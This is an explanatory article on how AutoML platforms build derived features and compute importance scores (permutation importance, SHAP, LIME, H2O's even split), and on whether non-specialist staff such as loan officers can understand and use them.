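# Automated feature engineering and importance scores in commercial machine-learning platforms, and whether they explain predictions to the staff who use them

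## Features, importance scores and the people who read them

An automated machine-learning (AutoML) platform is software that prepares a company's data, builds input columns from it, and trains and compares predictive models with little manual work. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, sales departments use them to predict which enquiries will turn into orders, and public agencies use them to sort cases by risk. The models are often too complicated to read directly, since a single one may combine hundreds of decision trees, so the platforms supply importance scores with them. An importance score is any number that ranks a model's input columns by how much they contribute to its accuracy or predictions. Users usually see the scores as a bar chart or a short list of reasons.

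Many of those users are decision-makers, here meaning staff who act on a model's output and have no training in machine learning, such as loan officers, fraud analysts, sellers and child-welfare screeners. What they can do with an importance score depends a good deal on what it measures, and the common kinds measure different things.

### One loan table, from columns to reasons

An imaginary lender has two tables. The applications table has one row per applicant, with the application date, monthly income, total debt and the date their last job ended. The cards table has one row per credit card, with its owner, limit, opening date and closing date. These are original columns, meaning columns in the lender's data before the platform transformed them.

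A model that predicts default (failure to repay) needs one row per applicant, so the platform computes new columns. It counts each applicant's rows in the cards table, compares the end date of their last job with the application date to flag anyone out of work, and divides debt by income. Each new column is a derived feature, computed from one or more original columns. A "feature" is any input column the model uses, original or derived.

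The lender also supplies the outcomes of past loans. The platform trains several kinds of model on most of these records, tests each one on the rest, and keeps the most accurate. That model then returns a probability of default for every new applicant. Suppose the average probability is 5% and one applicant's is 50%. The loan officer who opens that applicant's file sees the 50% and, beneath it, a ranked list: number of credit cards, +25 points; unemployment, +20 points.

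The cards table does not appear in that list. The officer cannot tell from the label "number of credit cards" whether the platform's count includes cards that the applicant closed years ago. A derived feature with a less obvious calculation would be even harder to check against the file.

In the United States such lists have legal weight. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons". Lenders usually score the features with a standard method and put the top scorers in the letter, as Cheon, Friedler and Ustun describe in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo set out one such procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They point out that the reasons are easy to find when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature. Most models that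 an AutoML platform picks do not work that way, so their scores take more calculation.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when somebody shuffles one column's values among the rows. The model stays the same and the column holds the same values overall, but those values no longer belong to the right people, so the column carries no information about who repaid. The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, models that combine many decision trees.

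An example with five past borrowers can show how it works. To keep the arithmetic easy, the model is a points rule that adds one point per credit card and three points for being out of work, and predicts default at six points or more.

| Borrower | Credit cards | Out of work | Points | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 2 | repays | repaid |
| B | 7 | no | 7 | defaults | defaulted |
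| C | 4 | yes | 7 | defaults | defaulted |
| D | 1 | yes | 4 | repays | repaid |
| E | 2 | no | 2 | repays | defaulted |

The rule gets four of the five right and misses E. Shuffling the card column moves every value down one row and E's value up to A, so the column reads 2, 2, 7, 4, 1. The points become 2, 2, 10, 7 and 1. The rule now wrongly rates B as safe and D as risky, still wrongly rates E as safe, and gets only A and C right. Accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, so the card column's importance is 40 percentage points. Shuffling the employment column the same way instead adds one error, on C. Accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, so that column's importance is 20 percentage points. A column that the rule ignores, such as the branch where the borrower applied, scores zero no matter how it is shuffled.

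The result of a single shuffle of five rows depends mostly on luck, though. There are 20 ways to give one of these borrowers another's card count, and the rule errs in 13 of them, or 65%. For employment, it errs in 7 of 20, or 35%. The original error rate was 20%, so the increases are 45 points for card count and 15 points for employment, which are steadier figures than one shuffle gives. Software gets a similar effect by repeating the shuffle and averaging the results.

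Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the measure as the error with the column scrambled divided by the error with the column intact. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the column, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. The card column scores 3.25 and the employment column 1.75. One chart may show the card column's result as "3.25" and another may show the same result as "45 points".

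Permutation importance describes one particular model. Fisher and colleagues stress that another model of nearly equal accuracy may rely on quite different columns, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) adds that the scores can mislead when columns are correlated. The scores also have no direction, so the 45 points don't show whether more cards raise or lower the risk. Nor do they show anything about borrower C.

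### Shapley values

The usual tool for explaining a single prediction is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the 45 percentage points between the applicant's risk of 50% and the average of 5%.

The trouble is that a feature's effect depends on what else the calculation already includes. Start from the average of 5%. Knowing only the number of credit cards gives 20%, a step of 15 points, and adding the unemployment then takes the figure to 50%, a step of 30. In the opposite order, knowing only the unemployment gives 15%, a step of 10, and the cards then add 35. The Shapley value is the average of a feature's steps over all the orders:

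- credit cards: ½ × (15 + 35) = 25 points
- unemployment: ½ × (10 + 30) = 20 points

The shares add up to exactly the 45 points. On their own, the many cards account for 15 points and the unemployment for 10. The other 20 arise because this applicant has both, and the method splits them evenly between the two features. The loan officer cannot see this in "+25, +20", because a model that always added 25 points for the cards and 20 for the unemployment, whether or not they occurred together, would produce the same list.

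For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all the features, *S* is any group of them without feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the average prediction when the model knows only the features in *S*. The bracket is the step that feature *i* adds to that group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. With two features, both fractions equal ½ and the formula reduces to the sums above.

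A model normally needs a value in every column, so the prediction when it "knows only" some of them is usually calculated by keeping the known values, filling in the others from the rest of the data, and averaging the resulting predictions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a small loan example with four equally common groups. Its model never approves women with bad credit, and it approves women with good credit with probability 18%, men with bad credit with 4.5% and men with good credit with 90%. The average is about 28%. For a woman with good credit, knowing only her gender gives 9% (the average of 0 and 18), and knowing only her credit gives 54% (the average of 18 and 90). The formula then assigns about +17 points to her good credit and about −28 to her gender. Shares can therefore be negative, and large positive and negative shares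 can partly cancel, as they do here, where her 18% prediction is only ten points below average.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this use of Shapley values SHAP, which now refers to a family of methods for computing them. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The shares must sum to the prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes must not get a smaller share. The computation grows quickly because each extra feature doubles the number of groups, and 20 features make more than a million. Software therefore either samples or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. The calculation is easy for a linear model with unrelated features, where a feature's share is its weight times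 the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each card adds two points of risk, an applicant with seven cards, where the average is three, gets a share of eight points.

### Global scores, surrogates and LIME

A global score, such as permutation importance, describes a model over many cases, while a local score, such as a Shapley value, describes one prediction. Qlik's *Understanding feature importance*, a help page for the analytics company's AutoML product, explains that permutation importance is computed over the whole dataset and has no direction, while SHAP importance is computed for each row and has a plus or minus sign. Averaging the sizes of many local scores also gives a global score, so a vendor can build a global chart with either method. *Feature Impact*, a chart on the competing platform DataRobot, uses permutation or SHAP. Global and local rankings can differ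 without either being wrong. A past bankruptcy might decide the few applications in which it occurs and still have a very low global score across a hundred thousand loans.

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, so that people can inspect the simple one instead. The lender might fit a small decision tree to the loan model's predictions. The tree learns to predict the model's output for each borrower, rather than whether the borrower repaid. Its value as an explanation depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the loan model does. If the tree agrees with the loan model on 70% of applicants, it gives a wrong account of the model for the other 30%. Whether the lender uses a surrogate can affect the reasons it gives customers. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compares explanations taken directly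 from a neural network with those from a proxy model that uses the same variables, and warns that different ways of producing explanations yield different results.

LIME builds a surrogate for one prediction at a time. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate thousands of variations on the case being explained. For the applicant at 50%, these would be files with different card counts or incomes, or perhaps with a job. The complex model scores every variation. LIME then gives more weight to the variations that most resemble the real file, selects a handful of features, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum only needs to match the model for files similar to the applicant's, but if the model is strongly non-linear even there, no weighted sum will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that an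 explanation may need different inputs from the model's own features, because people cannot always understand those features. This concern is particularly relevant to derived features. LIME is closely related to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression recovers the Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces the rule-of-thumb weights it gives the variations.

### Who sees which output

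The person who builds the model sees the most. This may be a data scientist or, since AutoML removes much of the programming, a business analyst. Qlik's *Understanding SHAP importance in experiment training* describes a chart that the builder sees after training, which summarises predictions on held-back data. Builders use global scores to decide which useless columns to drop and to look for leakage, which is information that will not exist when the model has to make real predictions. Qlik's example is a model that forecasts whether a sale will close and has the closing date among its inputs. That column would top the ranking, which would immediately alert the builder to the problem. Risk and compliance staff, who have to approve a model before a bank uses it, typically work from the same global charts and from written documentation.

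Decision-makers mostly see local output, often in a form that somebody else has designed. Qlik's *Generating SHAP datasets during predictions* explains how to export a table of row-level scores and load it into an analytics app, where business readers see the scores next to the predictions. Microsoft's sales software gives administrators much more detail than it gives sellers. A system administrator who sets up the model can open a pane, described in Microsoft's *View the influence of an attribute on the model*, that shows each attribute's influence and the success rate for each of its values over the past two years. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize leads through scores*, sellers see a score up to 100 for each lead (a potential customer), a grade from A to D, a trend arrow, and up to five positive and five negative reasons. One sample reason is that finance is a strong industry, and hovering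 over it shows that 64% of leads from that industry qualify within three days.

The people furthest from the model are those its predictions concern. In the United States, a borrower who is refused a loan gets a letter that lists up to four reasons, as the federal consumer-finance regulator recommends, and usually contains no numbers.

### What a decision-maker might need from a score

Microsoft encourages sellers to use the reasons to work out how to win the lead over. This is a demanding use, different from the builder's search for leakage, because sellers can't change some of the reasons, such as a customer being in finance. A loan officer looking at "+25, +20" might want to predict what the model will do with other applicants, detect that it is wrong about this one, or learn what would have to change to get a different answer, and each of these purposes needs a different kind of evidence.

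*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which a person who has the explanations can correctly predict the model's outputs. The test can use new cases (forward simulation) or an altered version of a case the person has already seen (counterfactual simulation). Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In the forward version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output on new cases, then studied the same 16 with explanations added and guessed again. The cases included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so participants could not score well by guessing the true answer instead of the model's output. On a table of census records, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, participants' accuracy averaged about 71% before they saw explanations, and LIME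 raised it by about 11 points. None of the four other methods produced a reliable gain on that table.

That is evidence that local scores can help people anticipate a model. But the participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, which Hase and Bansal required because the explanations rest on ideas such as conditional probability. A loan officer may not have taken such a course. Asking the officer whether the chart is clear also tells us little about whether it helps, since participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how useful they were to them.

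To show that people can detect wrong predictions, a study has to include some and check whether people override them while leaving the good ones alone. Testing whether people can guess what the model will predict is not enough. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 laypeople estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's internal weights and others saw only its output. Those shown a clear model with just two features were best at guessing its predictions. But the model valued every bathroom at $350,000, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who could not. The likely cause is information overload, because the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added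 a line of text pointing out the odd layout. These participants saw a model's weights rather than importance scores, so the result does not transfer directly, but it does distinguish the ability to predict a model's output from the ability to spot its errors.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it helps the person verify the answer, and that other explanations tend to raise trust whether or not the system is right. By that standard, "number of credit cards, +25" is useful to an officer who can open the credit file and count the cards, because doing so can expose a bad input. The explanation is much less useful if the count is correct but the model has learned to give it too much weight.

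To know what to change, an applicant needs to know what the model would predict if their data were different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. An importance score does not contain that information. In the worked example, the card count's share is 25 points, but replacing the applicant's card count with other people's would lower the average prediction by 35 points, to 15%, and closing one card could raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a positive SHAP share does not imply that raising the feature raises the output. Qlik nevertheless offers the interpretation that changing the top-ranked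 variable will change the outcome most, though it calls this simplistic.

Altering the column and running the model again would settle the matter. Cheon and colleagues do this systematically with a responsiveness score, the proportion of permitted changes to one feature that would turn a refusal into an approval. In their example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Paying off one loan or all three would win approval but paying off two would not, so the number of loans scores two thirds. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1, while age, which nobody can change, scores 0. They then fitted a standard statistical model to home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO and used SHAP and LIME to list four reasons for each refusal. Among these lists, 77.3% of those from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no feature whose change alone would have won approval. Part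 of this was unavoidable, because 59% of the refused applicants could not have succeeded by changing any single feature. For 22.2%, no permitted change or combination of changes would have worked, but the SHAP and LIME lists still contained four reasons for each of them.

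## How Deep Feature Synthesis and its successors build features

A data scientist could write the loan example's card count or debt-to-income ratio by hand in a few minutes. AutoML platforms generate hundreds of such columns at once, and the column names later appear in the ranked lists that decision-makers read. The best-known method for generating these columns is Deep Feature Synthesis, which James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni of MIT published in a 2015 paper of that name.

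### From linked tables to stacked columns

Suppose a shop keeps three tables. The customers table has one row per customer, the orders table has one row per order with the customer's number, and the items table has one row per item with its price and the order's number. The shop wants to predict which customers will come back, so the finished table needs one row per customer. The user tells the software which columns link the tables, and the algorithm applies every operation that suits each column's data type.

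Transformations use values from a single table, for instance to turn an order date into a day of the week. Aggregations combine many rows from a linked table into one value, such as the total price of all the items in an order. The algorithm can also copy values in the other direction, for example by adding a customer's year of birth to each of their orders.

"Deep" refers to the stacking of operations. The algorithm starts with the items table, which is furthest from the customers table, and aggregates its columns into the orders table. It treats the results as ordinary columns of the orders table, transforms them where it can, and aggregates all of that table's columns into the customers table. A feature's depth is the number of operations stacked to produce it, and the user sets the maximum.

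| Customer | Order | Item prices | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | £20, £30 | £50 | £25 |
| Ana | 2 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Ben | 3 | £40, £50, £60 | £150 | £50 |

The sum for each order is a feature of depth one. Averaging each customer's sums gives a feature of depth two, which is £30 for Ana and £150 for Ben. Featuretools, an open-source library that implements the algorithm, would name this feature `MEAN(orders.SUM(items.price))`. The name is read from the innermost brackets outward. `SUM` adds up the item prices in each order, then `MEAN` averages those totals over the customer's orders. In ordinary English, the feature is the average amount the customer spends per order.

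Other combinations don't translate as well. `SUM(orders.MEAN(items.price))` is £35 for Ana, the total of her orders' average item prices, and it is hard to think of a question it would answer. `MEAN(orders.MEAN(items.price))` is more misleading because it looks like "average item price". Ana bought three items for £60, so her average item price is £20, but the column holds £17.50 because her small order counts as much as her large one. A member of staff who checked the figure against her receipts would reasonably conclude that the software had miscalculated.

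The number of columns grows quickly. Five aggregations (such as sum, mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation) turn the price column into five columns in the orders table and then 25 in the customers table. The algorithm has no information about what a price is, so it produces both sensible and odd combinations. A later step selects among them based on how useful they are for prediction.

Kanter and Veeramachaneni tested the method in three data science competitions with nearly 1,000 participants in total. It beat most competitors in two of them and reached 94% of the best competitor's score in the third. This was a strong result for 2015, when feature engineering was still mostly manual. But the competitions scored only predictions, so the results don't show whether anyone could understand the features the method built.

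### DataRobot's Feature Discovery

DataRobot's *End-to-end Feature Discovery* demonstrates a commercial version on data from the grocery service Instacart, using three tables (users, orders and transactions) to predict whether a customer will buy a banana. The user picks the columns that join the tables, marks the date from which each prediction is made, and sets a time window for the records used to build features. The platform then generates hundreds of features.

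According to DataRobot's *Derived features*, heuristics decide which features to try, depending on the data types and the links between tables. Many of the available aggregations are easy to put into words, such as a customer's largest transaction, most frequent type of merchant, or time since last purchase. Entropy, skewness and kurtosis are harder. Entropy measures how evenly a customer's transactions spread over categories. If $p_k$ is the share of transactions in category *k*, it is

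$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

A customer who uses only one type of merchant has an entropy of 0 bits, and one who divides their transactions equally among four types has an entropy of 2 bits. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of values is, so a few expensive purchases among many cheap ones make it positive. Kurtosis measures how prone a set of values is to extremes, compared with a normal bell curve.

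A loan officer who saw "entropy of merchant types, +6 points" would need more than the definition. The officer would want to know which types of merchant the customer uses, and the feature doesn't record that. Someone who spends only at supermarkets and someone who spends only at casinos both have an entropy of zero.

DataRobot's feature names partly show how each feature was built. Features from the main table keep their original names. For the others, the name includes the secondary table, the original column in square brackets and the operation in parentheses. With an optional setting, DataRobot also computes statistics separately for each category, producing names such as `Spending(30 days min by Product_Type = B)`. This is the smallest amount the customer spent on product type B within a 30-day window. If a name is too long to fit on the screen, the user has to hover over it to read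 the rest.

Before building anything on the full data, DataRobot tests the candidate features on a sample and discards those that have little impact or duplicate others. In its documented example, it explored 200 features and kept 68. A downloadable log lists the reason for each removal. The documented criteria don't include readability, so if a plain column and an obscure one carry the same information, DataRobot may keep the obscure one and show its name in the explanations.

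For each derived feature, the person building the model can download the database code and open a lineage diagram, which shows the joins and operations leading from the original tables on the left to the finished feature on the right. One feature in the banana project counts the distinct days of the month on which a customer placed orders. The diagram for such a column shows the link between users and orders, the extraction of the day from the date, and the count. Someone who follows it could recompute the value for any customer, and might notice if the tables were joined on the wrong column.

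The diagram does not show why that count would help to predict banana purchases. People who order on many different days of the month probably order often, and frequent shoppers buy more of most things, so the feature may be an indirect measure of the number of orders. The relationship might also be a coincidence in the training data. The diagram would look the same either way, and telling the explanations apart takes a further experiment, such as training the model with the number of orders instead. A derived feature's lineage also does not show how much of its importance score belongs to each original column, a problem that the rival platform H2O Driverless AI addresses in its own way.

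### Features proposed by language models

Deep Feature Synthesis works from data types, so it cannot take into account that a body temperature of 38°C is a fever. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) describes CAAFE (context-aware automated feature engineering), a system that uses a language model to add this kind of knowledge.

CAAFE gives a language model a description of the dataset, the column names and types, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. The model returns Python code for new columns, with a comment on why each would be useful. CAAFE runs the code, trains a classifier with and without the new columns on ten random splits of the data, and keeps the columns if the average of two accuracy measures improves. It repeats this process ten times. For a dataset on sore throats, for example, the model generated `fever_and_rhinorrhea`,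 which is 1 if the patient has a temperature of at least 38 degrees and a runny nose, with a comment that the two symptoms are common in respiratory infections.

Hollmann and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 14 small datasets. The average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822, and AUC improved on 11 of the datasets. (AUC is roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But more than three quarters of the gain came from a single dataset of finished tic-tac-toe boards, where the task is to predict whether the first player won. GPT-4 used the rules of the game to write code that looks for completed lines, which raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.95. Over the other 13 datasets the average gain was about 0.006, and on the credit applicant dataset the AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.783.

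In the same experiments, Deep Feature Synthesis slightly lowered the average, to 0.791. The test was hardly fair, because the researchers set the method to add and multiply columns, so it could not aggregate across linked tables, which is what Kanter and Veeramachaneni designed it to do.

The comments make CAAFE's features much easier to follow than nested brackets, and they can expose a bad idea. Hollmann and colleagues made up a dataset for telling doctors from nurses by first name, and gave GPT-4 a biased sample in which all the women were nurses. GPT-4 proposed a column for names ending in "a", with a comment that such names might be more common among women. The researchers also warn that a language model may produce explanations that sound logical but have no basis in reality. CAAFE's test would not catch this, because it checks only whether a column improves the predictions, not whether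 the reason in the comment is true.

Deep Feature Synthesis has many successors, and recent comparisons disagree about their accuracy. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that language-model methods, including CAAFE, generally beat older automatic tools on 13 datasets. In *LATTEArena*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recombined the components of 15 published methods into 24 configurations and tested them on datasets chosen for their difficulty. On the classification tasks, the best configuration raised the test accuracy of a random forest by an average of 0.86 percentage points. When they passed the new features to AutoGluon, an AutoML system that combines several kinds of model, the average effect ranged from a loss of 0.73 points to a gain of 0.13, while Autofeat, an older tool without a language model, gained 0.31. One method gained 3.55 points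 on the validation data but lost 0.32 points in AutoGluon. Hao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the methods keep whatever scores well on a small validation set. Their default language model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

Accuracy and readability seem to conflict in feature engineering. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) criticizes the models for often choosing the same few operations, though a decision-maker might welcome the simpler features. Hao and colleagues found that features written as program code or in a compact formula notation tended to perform better than features described in plain language, because they allow more complicated calculations.

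Papers disagree about whether people can read the resulting features, partly because "readable" can mean several things. *LLM-FE* (2025) counts `Log_Cholesterol`, the logarithm of a heart patient's cholesterol level, as an interpretable feature. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes features that a language model derives from text, such as `struct_title_orthography_quality`, a score for a title's spelling and capitalisation. These features topped the SHAP ranking on all three of the paper's datasets, and the paper argues that they turn individual predictions into "transparent audit trails". However, *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) finds that the output of CAAFE and similar methods is often difficult for experts in the field to interpret or validate.

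### What makes a feature interpretable

In *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues separate these meanings. They had introduced models to professionals without machine-learning training in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, surgery and satellite monitoring. Confusion about the features was a major obstacle in every field. Child-welfare screeners, for instance, struggled more with the features than with the type of explanation. Developers want features that predict well and come in the format the model needs, but decision-makers may instead need some of the following properties.

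| Property | What it requires | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that users know | `x12` |
| Human-worded | The phrasing users would choose themselves | "gender is female: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | a car's colour, for predicting its top speed |
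| Trackable | A route back to the raw data | a "quality" score of unknown origin |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | "test grade over time" |

By these standards, `Log_Cholesterol` is readable but not understandable, unless the reader is used to working with logarithms. The spelling score's name consists of recognisable words, but nobody could recompute the score from it. DataRobot's lineage diagram makes a column trackable, and the downloadable code makes it simulatable for anyone who can read code, but neither makes it meaningful.

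Zytek and colleagues recommend keeping two versions of a feature, one for the model and one for people. If the model uses a square root, the explanation can square it. Standardised values can go back into their original units, and "gender is female: TRUE" can become "gender: female". Sometimes the raw data is more useful. Security analysts got more out of the relevant network logs than out of the features computed from them, and surgeons wanted to see the heart-rate trace next to its mean. This advice rests on the researchers' experience with these groups rather than on a controlled comparison, but it fits what Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found among 14 data science practitioners in *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge*. The practitioners were offered some features made by people and others made by Deep Feature Synthesis, and the clarity of a feature's meaning strongly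 affected whether they adopted it. In the paper's example, software given a table of heights and weights might derive the square root of height, while a person would derive the body mass index, which has a more complicated formula but is familiar from visits to the doctor.

### Selecting features that people say they understand

A platform could also avoid obscure features if it had a way to measure how obscure they are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose and validated it with 1,440 participants. People rate numerical features on eight statements and categorical features on nine. The statements cover what the feature means, how it is measured and why it might be relevant to the prediction. The questionnaire measures how well people think they understand a feature,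 and they could be mistaken.

Two studies in 2026 used the scale to choose features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, collected usable ratings from 54 people on two public datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one that predicts smoking from medical measurements. They took the ten most predictive features in each, kept the five that people rated most understandable, and compared the resulting model with one that used the five most predictive. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, repeated the exercise with fresh ratings and a shortlist of eight or nine features. Here is the balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two outcomes):

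| Study and model | Dataset | Five most predictive | Five most understandable from the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Explanations*, decision tree | phone | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| *Improving Explanations*, random forest | phone | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| *Improving Explanations*, decision tree | smoking | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| *Improving Explanations*, random forest | smoking | 75.70% | 75.49% |
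| *Integrating Feature Understandability*, random forest | phone | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| *Integrating Feature Understandability*, random forest | smoking | 75.40% | 75.54% |

The largest loss is about one and a half points, and most of the differences are negligible. But both columns describe models with only five features. In the later study, a random forest with all 24 medical features averaged 83.1% on the smoking data, so using only five features lowered the score by nearly eight points, whichever five they were. There was no such loss on the phone data.

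*Improving Explanations* did not test the explanations on users, and some of its samples are confusing even though the features are familiar. In one, the reason a customer will probably stay is that "their tenure of 6487.79 is more than average", with no unit. Others mention that a contract "is not Month-to-month" instead of giving its length. Unexpectedly, the raters found hearing in the left ear the least understandable medical feature, probably because they didn't know the measurement scale.

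The later study did test the explanations on 126 people recruited online. A simple rule turned SHAP scores into explanations of one or two sentences. After exclusions, 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Those based on understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the two versions side by side and picked the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features 185 times out of 300 for the phone data and 200 out of 300 for the smoking data, clearly more often than chance. For the smoking data, that version replaced two blood-test results, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

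So people prefer explanations that mention their age to ones that mention their creatinine, at least when they can compare the two. Rossberg and colleagues did not check whether participants understood either version or could use it to spot a wrong prediction. The candidate features were also original columns, such as age, weight and contract type, so nobody in these studies had to interpret an average of sums or the entropy of a customer's merchants.

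## How H2O Driverless AI credits a combined feature to its original columns

Driverless AI, H2O.ai's AutoML platform, often builds one derived feature from several original columns. It can show importance scores in two charts, one ranking the derived features, which H2O calls transformed features, and the other ranking the original columns. The chart of original columns is much easier to read because loan officers know what "income" means. To calculate the scores in that chart, the platform by default divides a combined feature's score equally among its columns.

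### A feature name, part by part

H2O's standard example of a derived feature is `32_NumToCatTE:BILL_AMT1:EDUCATION:MARRIAGE:SEX.0`, from data on credit card customers who may default. *Driverless AI Transformations* explains the parts of the name:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `32` | An index number for the settings of this particular transformation |
| `NumToCatTE` | The type of transformation, "numeric to categorical target encoding" |
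| `BILL_AMT1:EDUCATION:MARRIAGE:SEX` | The original columns: the amount of a card bill, education, marital status and sex |
| `0` | The outcome that the averages refer to, always 0 if there are only two outcomes |

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome among the rows in that category. In H2O's house-price example, the platform replaces "NY" with $550,000, the average price of the New York properties in the data. Floor area can take too many values for this to work directly, so the platform first sorts the areas into ten bins with equal numbers of houses. A house of 1,700 square feet falls in the bin from 1,572 to 1,749, so the platform replaces its area with $345,000, the average price in that bin.

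The credit card feature does the same with four columns. The platform bins the bill amounts, groups customers who share a bin, education level, marital status and sex, and gives each customer the default rate of their group. Ten bins, four education levels, three marital statuses and two sexes would make 240 groups. A value of 0.3 means that about 30% of the customers in that group defaulted. Most people could understand this if somebody told them, but they could hardly work it out from the feature's name, which doesn't show where the bins begin and end.

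Small groups make target encoding risky. If a group has only one member and that customer defaulted, the group's default rate is 100%, and the new column repeats the answer the model is supposed to predict. The model would do very well in training and badly on new customers. Driverless AI therefore uses out-of-fold estimates. It divides the training data into parts called folds and calculates the group average for each customer from the other folds only. NVIDIA's *nvtabular.ops.TargetEncoding* describes the same precaution. Suppose a group has ten customers, five in each of two folds, with two defaults in fold A and one in fold B. The customers in fold A get a value of 20% and those in fold B get 40%. An analyst who looked up the group's records would find a default rate of 30%, which matches neither value.

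*Task 6*, part of an H2O tutorial, directs users to the list of important variables, where some of these names begin with `CVTE` (target encoding of a categorical column) and others may begin with `NumToCatTE`.

### The even split

According to H2O's *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, the platform obtains Shapley values for the derived features from XGBoost and LightGBM, two libraries that build models out of many decision trees. It then divides each value equally among the feature's source columns, a method H2O calls Naive Shapley. If `CVTE:age:income.0` has a Shapley value of 5, age and income each get 2.5.

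A column that feeds several derived features collects a share from each of them, so the score of original column *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{k\,:\,j\in C_k}\frac{\phi_k}{|C_k|}$$

where $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of derived feature *k*, and $C_k$ is the set of original columns that went into it. The only thing the formula takes from $C_k$ is the number of columns. It would give the same answer whether the model's predictions depended on age, on income or on both.

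If every derived feature comes from a single column, no score has to be divided between columns, and the method does no harm. H2O's demonstrations use a credit card model of this kind. The derived feature `10_PAY_0`, which comes from a column on late payment, has a global score of 0.484314 in *Shapley Values for Transformed Features of MOJO Models Demo*. The original column `PAY_0` has the same score in *Original Feature Importance Explainer for MOJO Models (Naive Shapley method) Demo*.

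### A test on four equal groups

A hypothetical lender's applicants fall into four equally large groups by age and income, and default depends only on income. The platform combines the two columns into one target-encoded feature, and the model returns that feature's value as its prediction. The average prediction is 10%.

| Group | Default rate | Value of the combined feature | Even split | Correct Shapley values |
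|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, younger | 15% | +5 | income +2.5, age +2.5 | income +5, age 0 |
| Low income, older | 15% | +5 | income +2.5, age +2.5 | income +5, age 0 |
| High income, younger | 5% | −5 | income −2.5, age −2.5 | income −5, age 0 |
| High income, older | 5% | −5 | income −2.5, age −2.5 | income −5, age 0 |

The correct values follow from adding the columns in both orders. For a low-income applicant, adding income first moves the prediction from 10% to 15%, and adding age then leaves it there. In the opposite order, adding age first leaves the prediction at 10%, because each age group is half low-income and half high-income. Adding income then moves it to 15%. Income contributes 5 percentage points in either order, and age contributes nothing. The even split nevertheless gives age as much credit as income, both for each applicant and in the global ranking.

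H2O states that the method assumes the columns are independent. They are independent in this example, because low incomes are equally common among younger and older applicants, but the result is still wrong. The even split is correct only if the columns contribute equally to the prediction being explained, which is a much stronger condition.

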